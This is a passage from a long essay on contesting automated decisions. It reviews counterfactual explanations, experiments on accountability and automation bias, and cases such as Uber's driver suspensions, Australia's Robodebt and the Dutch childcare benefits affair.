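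In one of their examples, an employer's model rejects Kenji, who would have got the job if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The first counterfactual gives him recourse, and the second gives him a reason to demand that the employer revoke the decision. He does not have to prove that he would have been good at the job, because the rule against discrimination is about how the employer treats him, and the second counterfactual is direct evidence of that.

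But an employer that uses counterfactuals to give advice will probably never produce the second one. Advice has to concern things people can change, such as their experience, and discrimination is often based on things they can't easily change, such as race or age. The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of characteristics, because they have to be tested in combination. A model might still reject a woman of colour if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to try. An employer that chooses which results to disclose can leave out the damaging ones, a practice that Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking".

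Huang and Grote propose letting the person choose several queries. Wachter and colleagues had already suggested something similar, an interface through which individuals or auditors could request counterfactuals from the model that made the decision. The number of queries has to be limited because someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people.

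People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows all about his own life but not which part is relevant. Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected after a personality test, knew that he had bipolar disorder but may not have connected it with the test. A case worker who knew the law and the model could have suggested the right question. Providing case workers would cost more than sending everyone an automatic explanation. Their advice could also help people manipulate their applications, which is easier for those who already have money and connections.

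### Arguing about the rule itself

The translator might accept every fact in his file and still think the bank's rule is wrong. He might argue that a threshold of 0.60 is too strict, or that the bank should not count the gap in his earnings from when he cared for his father. The evidence about accuracy would not settle either argument. Similarly, a student could admit to using AI in an exam and argue that the school should allow it.

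In 2021 Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer proposed Algocate, an interactive tool that produces evidence for and against a decision and lets people challenge or defend it by appealing to norms. Freiesleben and colleagues like the idea but think it would be difficult to implement. Someone would have to write all the norms in formal logic and rank the arguments by strength. A bank could perhaps do this for a rule about missing documents, but it is hard to see how it would rank a son's duty to his father against the risk of default.

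Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, also separate explaining a decision from justifying it, and argue that the people who receive a decision must find it justified. By this standard, the bank must do more than follow its own threshold. However, an applicant may reject a good justification, a problem that Freiesleben and colleagues avoid.

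### What the applicant knows and what the bank has to compute

The kinds of evidence require different work, which matters for the dispute between the institutional and technical camps.

The guarantee comes from talking to the translator. Research on the model's internals could not reveal it, because the information was never in the model. He needs a person who will read the document and has the authority to override the score.

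To show that models disagree about the translator's case, the data team has to train the other models, which takes time and money. The translator can't produce this evidence by telling the bank more about himself, and a sympathetic clerk can't produce it either. The bank has little reason to pay for evidence against itself unless someone forces it to.

Contesting the wrong debt takes information from both the translator, who knows that he does not owe the money, and the bank, which knows how the model responds when the entry changes. Proving discrimination often takes information from both sides too, because the applicant may suspect which characteristic mattered, but only a test can confirm it. European law arguably already gives people some access to this evidence.

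None of this requires anyone to read a model's internal workings, which weakens the claim that organisations cannot correct individual decisions until researchers make models interpretable. Freiesleben and colleagues expect that methods for reading a model's internals would not be enough on their own either, but they did not test any. Such methods could still suggest which inputs to vary, though the bank needs ordinary technical tools with or without them.

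The value of an explanation also depends on what happens after the complaint. Wachter and colleagues point out that if a person makes a new decision and ignores the model, explaining the old decision has no practical effect on the new one. In that case, the translator would do better to prepare evidence about his finances. If the bank instead corrects his data and reruns the model, knowing which entries matter is much more useful.

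Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions to see how access to evidence relates to success. Among the 120 disputes that had ended, claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least some access to evidence and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. Success meant a favourable judgment, order or regulatory finding, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

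The difference is striking but probably exaggerates the effect of access. Stewart accepts that strong cases are more likely to reach court and that the numbers do not show what would happen if more people got evidence. One researcher classified all the cases, and in borderline ones the classification depended on whether claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with strong cases are better able to do. Even with full scrutiny of the algorithms, six cases against online platforms failed because a US law, Section 230, protected the platforms from liability.

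Stewart, like Freiesleben and colleagues, proposes that people should be able to test decisions with changed inputs before they go to court. But some evidence can't be found in any single person's file. In 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, whose hiring software filtered out applicants over 55. The agency could show this because it examined results across many applicants.

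Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that both sides want the same thing, since a bank gains when it lends to someone who will repay. They leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate when interests conflict. Interests can conflict even when the mistake is obvious. If the translator wants to borrow €500 and a proper review would cost the bank €80 in staff time, correcting the mistake may cost the bank more than it would earn from the loan.

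## What experiments show about giving and receiving reasons

Reviewing the translator's €500 loan could still be worth the cost to the bank if expecting to face people like him makes clerks read the next hundred files more carefully. Vallor and Vierkant's claim that answering to others makes people better at their work depends on effects like this. Psychologists have tested a modest version of the claim in hundreds of experiments. They typically compare participants who are told they will have to justify their judgements with participants who are not.

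Other researchers have studied the people who receive explanations. An explanation may help a refused applicant decide whether to contest the decision, or it may only make the applicant feel better about being refused.

### When having to answer improves a judgement

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the early experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). Accountability sometimes reduced a bias, sometimes did nothing and sometimes made the bias worse. The conditions for the good effects were fairly demanding. People think most carefully and self-critically if they learn, before they have formed an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience that:

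- holds views they don't know
- cares about accuracy
- cares more about how they reach a judgement than about which one they reach
- is reasonably well informed
- has a legitimate reason to ask

*Reimagining accountability in K–12 education* (Gill, Lerner and Meosky, 2016) applies the review to schools. It lists four things that can make people feel accountable: somebody is watching, others can trace the work to them, they expect to give reasons, or they expect consequences from an assessment. In the laboratory experiments it cites, people who had to justify their decisions worked harder, paid more attention to evidence and relied less on stereotypes. They were also slower to blame a person for something that circumstances had caused. A clerk who behaved this way would help the translator, who has a gap in his earnings from when he cared for his father.

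A clerk hears the translator's complaint only after refusing him, and people who have already committed to a decision look for ways to justify it. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence agencies, list defensiveness among the perverse effects of accountability, along with a tendency to put more into a failing course of action. Somebody else should therefore review the refusal. Any gain in the clerk's own care will come in later cases, provided he expects complaints about them.

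How hard the clerk thinks also depends on whom he expects to answer to. When people know what their audience thinks, they can easily protect themselves by agreeing with it. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, call this the acceptability heuristic. If the clerk knows that the manager he answers to likes the model, he can simply follow the score. He has to think harder if he answers to an ombudsman whose views he can't guess.

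Under *process accountability*, people answer for how they reached a decision, and under *outcome accountability* they answer for how it turned out. In most experiments, process accountability worked better. Patil and colleagues cite studies in which it led people to search for information more thoroughly, estimate probabilities better and give up sooner on losing investments. One suggested reason is that people can always follow a defensible procedure, but having to produce good results in an uncertain world makes them too anxious to think flexibly. But the advantage depends on the task. Bart de Langhe and colleagues found that outcome accountability hurt performance on simple analytical tasks and helped on tasks where people had to take in a pattern as a whole.

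In lending, a clerk who answers for outcomes can also protect himself by refusing more people, because wrongly refused applicants never show up in the bank's repayment figures. Tetlock and Mellers describe a similar tactic at the food company H. J. Heinz, where division managers got bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying early for services, at a cost to the company as a whole.

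Process accountability can also go wrong. Patil and colleagues point out that in most of the laboratory studies, participants did not know what the evaluator regarded as a good procedure, so their best defence was to think the matter through. Bank clerks usually have a manual and soon learn which phrases satisfy the compliance department, so they may be able to give reasons without thinking. The experimenters also tended to show more respect to people who answered for their process, for example by promising to interview them about their thinking, and some of the benefit may come from that respect. Changing a word or two in a polite request for reasons can make it sound hostile.

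People can also spend the extra effort on the wrong things. Tetlock and Mellers cite research in which accountable people were more easily distracted by cues that carried almost no useful information. For example, a clerk who rereads the translator's covering letter may start to give weight to his hobbies.

### Answering for decisions made with a machine

Unlike the clerk, few of these participants had a machine's recommendation in front of them. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students that shows how much difference a recommendation makes. The students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press the right button in response to each of 100 events. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them the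 aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map never were.

The aid gave no alert for six of the events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. For another six events, the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed this wrong advice an average of 3.92 times out of six, and only one student never followed it. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy. Its alerts and recommendations were each right 94% of the time, but students estimated both figures at about 82%. Students with the aid still did better overall than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, because it helped them with the other 88 events.

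Skitka and her collaborators use the term *automation bias* for two kinds of mistake. People make errors of omission when they overlook a problem because a machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission when they follow the machine despite better evidence or without checking.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces these errors. Students did the same kind of simulated flying. The experimenters told most of them in advance that they would have to justify one aspect of their work. Depending on the group, this was their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their response times or their tracking of the target. The rest did not have to justify anything. Students who had to justify their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of omission and commission. Those who had to justify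 their response times or tracking did not benefit in the same way.

This is fairly direct evidence that accountability can make people check a machine, at least during a laboratory session. It also suggests that the bank should be careful about what it holds clerks accountable for. Holding them accountable for how many files they close in an hour doesn't help the caterer.

Results for professional pilots were less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights with similar opportunities for error. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because professionals already feel about as accountable as an experimenter could make them. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experimenters had made them so, were more likely to check the automation against other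 instruments and made fewer errors. This comparison is weaker evidence because the experimenters did not control who felt accountable, and a conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check more. Either way, a notice telling clerks that they are accountable may have very little effect.

In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, a master's thesis, Wilkins (2019) found only two earlier studies of accountability in work with automation, and notes that in both the researcher was present as an authority figure. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures: how many resources the players shared, their own scores and the partner's scores. They did not differ significantly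 in how prepared they felt to justify themselves. People who think nobody is collecting data may not bother to try, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of having to give reasons. Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long such effects last, which matters because most of the experiments are short and a bank clerk may do the job for years.

### How often reviewers catch a model's mistakes

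Laws that provide for human intervention rely on the human noticing when the model is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. In one randomised experiment cited in the report, 2,784 people annotated material with the help of suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. A bank clerk who can confirm a refusal with one click but has to write a page to overrule it will probably confirm it, so the bank can at least make refusals easier to overrule.

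People also reject correct advice from AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, received advice and could then change their answer. When the AI contradicted them, both groups were significantly more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The cadets were less likely than the public to accept wrong advice, but they did not seem any more willing to accept correct advice. The experiment covers only errors of commission, so it can't show how often people overlook a problem that the AI didn't flag.

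Rejecting good advice matters more as models improve. Suppose the bank's model is right about 950 of 1,000 applicants and the clerk catches 20 of its 50 mistakes. He cancels out the gain if he also overrules the model in 20 of the 950 cases it got right, which is only about 2% of them. So a duty to justify every decision could leave applicants no better off if it just makes clerks more suspicious of the model. Patil and colleagues mention an experiment in which Hal Arkes and colleagues gave people an explicit rule for a prediction task. Participants who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to use the rule. Patil and colleagues interpret this as a search for something better, which is admirable when the rule is poor but lowers accuracy when the rule is good.

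Many participants in this research had no reason to care about the answers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) discusses ten experiments that found automation bias. In five, paid online workers did tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In two, experts did work unlike their own. In the other three, experts did realistic tasks, and the evidence of bias was much weaker. Four further studies found no automation bias, all with experts doing realistic work.

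*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not eliminate it. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the person's attention. A loan officer who knows lending and does well with one difficult file may do badly with ninety files and frequent phone calls.

Giving reviewers an explanation of the model may not much change how often they agree with it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made parole decisions alone, with an AI, and with an AI plus explanations about its fairness. They agreed with the AI in 58.9% of cases without the explanations and 56.6% with them. With 48 people in the comparison, a difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.305). The measure also includes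 agreement with the AI when it was wrong and when it was right, so even a large fall would not have shown that people were catching its errors. The improvement in fairness mentioned in the paper's title is a separate result.

### From the laboratory to the office

Some of the good effects of accountability extend to professionals. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, describes an experiment in which regulators and students did an exercise that involved judging a case with conflicting and incomplete information. The results suggest that accountability can change how long professional regulators take over a decision, help them recall information more accurately and keep them from giving too much weight to whatever they read last. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, which covers 266 experiments published between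 1970 and 2016, finds many desirable effects on individual decisions but warns that they do not always carry over to public administration.

*A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) lends some support to that warning. The researchers tested an accountability intervention at a company where 3,266 managers rated 17,149 employees, and found no evidence that it narrowed the gap between the ratings of white and minority employees. They doubt that a lack of statistical power or inattentive managers can explain this. In a supplementary online experiment, similar wording did change people's decisions. The company experiment tested only one intervention in one workplace, but it measured real employee ratings, which makes it more useful than another online exercise for predicting what a bank's new policy will do.

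Results from schools are more encouraging. In Cincinnati, teachers became substantially better at raising their students' achievement during and after a year in which peers evaluated them, according to research that Gill and colleagues cite. The peers assessed only how the teachers taught, not their students' test results. Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff found that IMPACT, the evaluation system in Washington, D.C., also raised achievement. Vredenburgh criticises IMPACT because dismissed teachers could not find anybody to explain their results. Evaluation can evidently improve teaching overall and still leave some teachers without an explanation they could fairly ask for.

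Observers in Washington visited each teacher's classroom several times, which takes far more work than telling people they are accountable. The bank could similarly have an experienced colleague go through a sample of each clerk's decisions with him every month, including some refusals that nobody complained about. Gill and colleagues say more research is needed on which of these professional forms of accountability are worth the resources they require.

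### What people make of the reasons they get

Experiments on receiving reasons mostly ask people how fair a decision seems. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Reuben Binns and colleagues described automated decisions about matters such as loans, insurance and promotions, and explained them in four styles. An explanation might show how much each input counted, identify a change that would have altered the result, describe a similar past case, or give statistics about people in the same categories. The style mattered mainly when participants saw several to compare. When they saw only one, differences between the situations obscured any effect of the explanation. A refused loan applicant normally gets one letter in one style, so a bank's choice of style may do little to make its decisions seem fairer.

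Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, compared the main safeguards by asking 267 people to judge a loan procedure that varied in whether it included an explanation, human oversight or a chance to contest the decision. Explanations improved people's view of the information they got, and a chance to contest improved their view of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either view.

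The participants were judging a description, so the experiment can measure what people want from a procedure before they have been through it, but not whether the procedure works. A reviewer who caught half of the bank's mistakes would be very valuable even if mentioning her made the procedure sound no fairer. The result is therefore less of a problem for laws that rely on human involvement than it might seem.

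Older research on hearings suggests that people may rate a procedure as fairer if they get to speak, even when nothing they say can change the decision. In an experiment that Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published in 1990, the experimenter set students a work goal. Some students could give their views before the goal was set, some only after it was announced, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change anything still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did. If the bank lets the caterer talk for ten minutes and then confirms a refusal it had already decided on, she may leave with a better opinion of the bank.

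Reasons can also persuade people without containing any information. In 1978 Ellen Langer and colleagues published a study in which a researcher asked people at a photocopier to let her go first. When she had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new. When she had twenty pages, 24% agreed whether she gave no reason or the empty one, compared with 42% when she said she was in a rush. A refused loan is more like the larger request because more is at stake, so the caterer may well read her letter more critically than people in the queue listened to the smaller request.

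Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) had thirty people use a prototype that gave nutrition recommendations with no explanation, an empty one or a real one. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. The groups were too small to establish that the two are equal, and the stakes were low. But the design is a good one for the bank to copy, because it separates the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving an explanation.

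### Losing in court

A much larger study in 2026 dealt with higher stakes. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had used AI to help reach a decision and had ruled against them. Some participants got an explanation of how the AI worked, others learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release about the study, gives these average ratings on seven-point scales:

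| Rating | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

The shifts are large, but they mostly move people from distrust to near the middle of the scale. Even with an explanation, the average participant leaned slightly towards appealing. The researchers found that explanations raised trust mainly by making the process seem fairer. A feeling of respect was the strongest factor, accounting for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. That figure may overstate the role of respect, because participants rated both respect and trust themselves, and someone who likes the court in general may rate both higher.

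The hopeful interpretation is *warranted acceptance*, in which people who understood the ruling saw that an appeal had little chance, and the explanation saved them the expense of one. The suspicious interpretation is *pacification*, in which people felt better treated and became less willing to contest the ruling, whether or not it was correct. The reported results fit both interpretations because they do not separate correct rulings from wrong ones. Participants also had to imagine the case, whereas a real litigant might know that she had paid the disputed debt and have the receipt.

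The role of respect makes pacification the more worrying possibility. If people trusted the ruling because the court took the trouble to explain it, a courteous letter that said very little might have earned nearly as much trust. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues fear that explanation software could win trust in the same way.

Feeling respected still has some value. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes theories that value a chance to contest decisions because it corrects errors from theories that value it because it respects people's dignity. On a dignity theory, the Dublin explanations may have done people some good even if they corrected nothing. But a court hardly respects a litigant by reassuring her into dropping an appeal she ought to win, so a lower intention to appeal can't be counted as a success on either kind of theory until we know which appeals people gave up.

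### An experiment that could tell acceptance from pacification

Researchers could find out by varying whether the decision is correct as well as whether people get an explanation. They would then count the appeals against correct and wrong decisions separately. Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 people, rightly in 800 cases and wrongly in 200. These invented figures show what the two interpretations predict:

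| | Appeals against the 800 correct refusals | Appeals against the 200 wrong refusals | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| An explanation that helps people judge | 200 | 140 | 340 |
| An explanation that pacifies them | 280 | 70 | 350 |

Both explanations reduce appeals by about a third, and a study that recorded only the total could not tell them apart. Yet one leads to 40 more challenges to wrong refusals and the other to 30 fewer. The informative quantity is the gap between two appeal rates:

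D = (share of wrong decisions that people appeal) − (share of correct decisions that people appeal)

In this example, D is zero without an explanation, because people appeal half of each kind. The explanation that helps them judge raises D to 45 percentage points (70% − 25%). The pacifying explanation reduces the number of appeals but leaves D at zero (35% − 35%).

Participants would need a way to recognise a mistake, which the translator's letter about €200 more income did not give him. If every letter in the experiment were like that one, participants could only guess, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that explanations never help. They should therefore compare three letters: one that lists the entries the bank relied on, one that is true but leaves out the mistaken entry, and an empty one like Eiband and colleagues'. If the empty letter reduced appeals against wrong decisions,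 that would be good evidence of pacification.

Experiments would also be more informative with real stakes, since people who say they would appeal often don't. Participants could take a test for money, marked by an AI, with deliberate errors in some of the marks. Anyone who lost money could appeal for a small fee, refunded if the appeal succeeded. Because the experimenters would know the right marks, they could count corrected errors instead of asking participants how fair the process felt. The sums would be tiny compared with losing a home or a court case, so the results would be better evidence about whether people can spot errors than about whether they can keep contesting them.

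To test explanations without deliberately making wrong rulings, which would be unethical, a court could choose at random which of two kinds of explanation each person gets, and later ask independent experts to re-examine a sample of the decisions. The sample would have to include unchallenged decisions, because people whom an explanation has wrongly pacified do not appeal. Research on real cases is far from this at present. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of the evidence, found no study of how an AI-assisted process in a British justice setting affected the people whose cases went through it. The evaluations it covers relied on tool operators' own reports of time saved and satisfaction with the outputs.

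## Whether complaints and appeals correct a faulty system

Until someone runs such experiments, the best evidence comes from systems whose failures became public and from what happened to the people who complained about them.

A complaint can lead an organisation to correct one decision or to change the system that produced it. Vallor and Vierkant's hope that people improve by answering to others depends on the system changing.

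### Uber's automatic suspensions

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber used software that flagged European drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings and suspended their accounts. Suspended drivers earned nothing through Uber until their accounts were active again. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, mentions two grounds for suspicion: taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. A driver who took a detour around a closed road might well look like one who was trying to raise the fare.

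In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained about Uber to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. The case moved to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint first led to two fines, €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU. In August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a third fine, of €824,990,000, after finding that Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers, in breach of the GDPR, and had told them too little about those decisions.

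Uber disputes much of this. Its spokesperson called the fine "disproportionate" and said the company's policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions. Uber says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation, but the Dutch authority says software sometimes removed drivers with low ratings permanently. Uber also says few people were affected. It cites the 126 drivers in Europe who lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, a count that excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud.

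The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* confirms that Uber has stopped the violations and that its appeal is pending. The case covers incidents up to 2022, so the practice probably ended about four years before the fine, and the fine can't have caused the change. The complaint, the investigation or other drivers' lawsuits may have caused it, but the order of events doesn't prove that any of them did.

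The fine comes to about €4.8 million for each of the 171 complainants, but they receive none of it. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers, is preparing a separate suit for compensation. A court may also annul the fine. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites an analysis that found that courts had annulled or companies were contesting close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far.

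Drivers who went to court themselves got faster but narrower results. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes an order to reinstate drivers whom Uber had dismissed without further explanation or a right of appeal. Uber had taken no part in that case. In another case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 that Uber's human reviews were only symbolic, and that trade secrecy did not justify withholding information relevant to explaining the decisions. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a court found six months later that Uber had still not complied. By then Uber owed two drivers €584,000 in penalties, or €4,000 a day for 146 days. The drivers' union ADCU complains in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that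 Uber had only sent the drivers more details of the human review that the court had already dismissed.

Uber now promises in *Understanding why drivers and delivery partners can lose access to their accounts* that there will "always be a manual human review". Except in the most serious cases, drivers can ask for a review of any decision that removes their access for more than seven days and that they can't resolve themselves. A driver suspended for six days loses most of a week's income and can contact customer support, but the policy doesn't promise a review. Uber could publish how often reviewers overrule the software, which would help show whether the new reviews are better than the symbolic ones.

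### Robodebt and the rulings nobody published

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt, launched in 2015, spread people's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. The Department of Human Services compared what benefit recipients had reported with tax records, and planned to apply the process to about 866,857 possible overpayments, according to the inquiry report that Self-Employed Australia reproduces.

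Recipients got letters about an income discrepancy that was sometimes years old. If they couldn't produce payslips or bank statements to explain it, the department could use its average and demand the money. Officials had previously done more of this checking themselves, for instance by asking employers. Under Robodebt, a person who had earned money for half the year and correctly claimed benefits for the other half had to prove that she owed nothing. The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each.

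Many people challenged their debts, and some won. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Shorten, the minister responsible, told parliament that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had questioned the legal basis for averaging in a series of decisions from 2016 onwards. The tribunal could set aside the debt in front of it but could not stop the department from using the same method on the next person. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". According to the Canberra Times, the department avoided publicity by not appealing to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public. Few people outside the department therefore knew what the tribunal had ruled or how many rulings there were.

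Losing appeals quietly made financial sense for the department. If one recipient in 100 had appealed and every one had won, the department would have given back roughly A$7.6 million and kept more than A$740 million. Information about rulings did not always reach the department's own officials either. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read a significant 2017 ruling that the department could not legally enforce such debts.

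Unlike the tribunal, the courts could correct the scheme, but only if a case lasted long enough to reach a judgment. Madeleine Masterton sued in the Federal Court in early 2019, and the department then reduced her debt to zero, which left her with no debt to dispute. Deanna Amato could still sue after the department dropped her debt, because it had taken her tax refund and her lawyers could claim interest on the money. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was invalid, and the court made orders to that effect. The same month, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an official overview of the inquiry's report, notes that the scheme had been under heavy public criticism since the end of 2016.

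The inquiry's report of July 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It described dishonesty and collusion to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and found it just as disheartening that the outside checks were ineffective. The ombudsman, the information commissioner, the office that supervises government legal work and the tribunal had not presented "any hindrance to the Scheme's continuance". In Bovens's terms, Robodebt had several forums. People asked questions and one forum repeatedly passed judgement, but the scheme itself faced no consequences for more than three years.

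Compensation took longer still. The government agreed to an A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020, and a court approved another in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what it had wrongly recovered. The government has accepted all 56 of the inquiry's recommendations, at least in principle. But Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* pointed out that debt letters still gave people little information about how their debts arose, and that software still made some decisions that left people without income.

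### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In Australia, people won their appeals, but the scheme continued. Dutch parents mostly lost their appeals because the courts accepted the rule that was ruining them financially.

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents a benefit towards childcare, and parents pay the rest. For years, if parents could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. For example, a mother who received €12,000 and could not account for €300 of her own contribution would have owed the full €12,000. If officials decided that parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, they also refused them a normal payment plan. Many parents never learned what they were supposed to have done wrong, and some who asked for their files received pages that officials had blacked out.

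Software helped choose whom to investigate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning model, in use from 2013, that gave applications a risk score and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who was not told why the scores were high. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's risk indicators included whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, and ruled this discriminatory. Investigators suspected other families without using any model, because they distrusted those families' childminding agency.

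One such investigation exposed the affair. The National Ombudsman's 2017 report, *No Power Play but Fair Play*, found that the tax authority had been disproportionately harsh with 232 families, many of them clients of a single agency. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, had been collecting their cases. That year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, also wrote a memo saying that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the families. Managers did not act on the memo, and it became public only in 2020.

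Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law that it had upheld for years. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary inquiry blamed the courts and parliament as well as the tax authority and ministers. The government resigned the following month.

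### Rules that anybody could read

Better tools for interpreting models would have done little for the people in either benefits scandal. Robodebt's central calculation was a division by 26. Before the launch, the department received legal advice that the scheme did not comply with the legislation, and it later received the tribunal's reasoning in writing. In the Netherlands, an official might have been able to see from an interpretable model why a file had been selected for checking, which would have helped somewhat. But a list of the model's inputs was enough to show that it used citizenship, and explaining a risk score would not have changed the rule under which a missing €300 cost a family €12,000.

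Uber's case is less clear, because a fraud detector can be hard to interpret. But Burrell would call it secrecy, because the dispute in the Amsterdam courts was about information that Uber declined to hand over, citing security and trade secrets.

Supporters of tested reliability can cite Robodebt as evidence for their view. Before sending any letters, the department could have taken 1,000 old files with known fortnightly earnings, applied the averaging to them and counted the false debts. This test would have required no complaints or theory of accountability, but it would still have required someone who wanted to know the result and had the power to stop the launch.

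Robodebt's simplicity also helped its critics. Anybody with a payslip and a calculator could show that averaging produced a false debt, and the same demonstration worked for thousands of other people. If a neural network had overestimated their earnings instead, each person could have shown that their own figure was wrong, but outsiders could not easily have shown that the errors had one cause. Faults in opaque models may therefore be under-represented among famous scandals. That is a good reason to do technical work, although comparing results across many people, as the EEOC did with iTutorGroup, can expose some of the same faults.

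### Fifty million reversals

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has since made complaint handling routine for online platforms. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons that says whether it used automated means. Most platforms must also let users complain for free for at least six months, and may not decide those complaints by automated means alone. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified outside body, but its decisions do not bind the platform.

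The researchers Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci counted 353 million statements of reasons from eight large social media platforms in the first 100 days of the EU's public database, which opened in September 2023. The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and that platforms had reversed almost 50 million of them, or about 30%. The outside bodies handle far fewer disputes. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed a little over 1,800 about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

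A 30% reversal rate doesn't mean that 30% of all the platforms' decisions were wrong, because people choose whether to complain. It doesn't show how well complaints work either. Suppose two platforms each remove a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly, and their reviewers reverse every wrong removal that a user challenges and no others. The first platform puts a complaint button under each notice, while the second hides a long form in its help pages.

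| | Easy to complain | Hard to complain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct removals that users challenge | 160,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong removals that users challenge | 40,000 | 8,000 |
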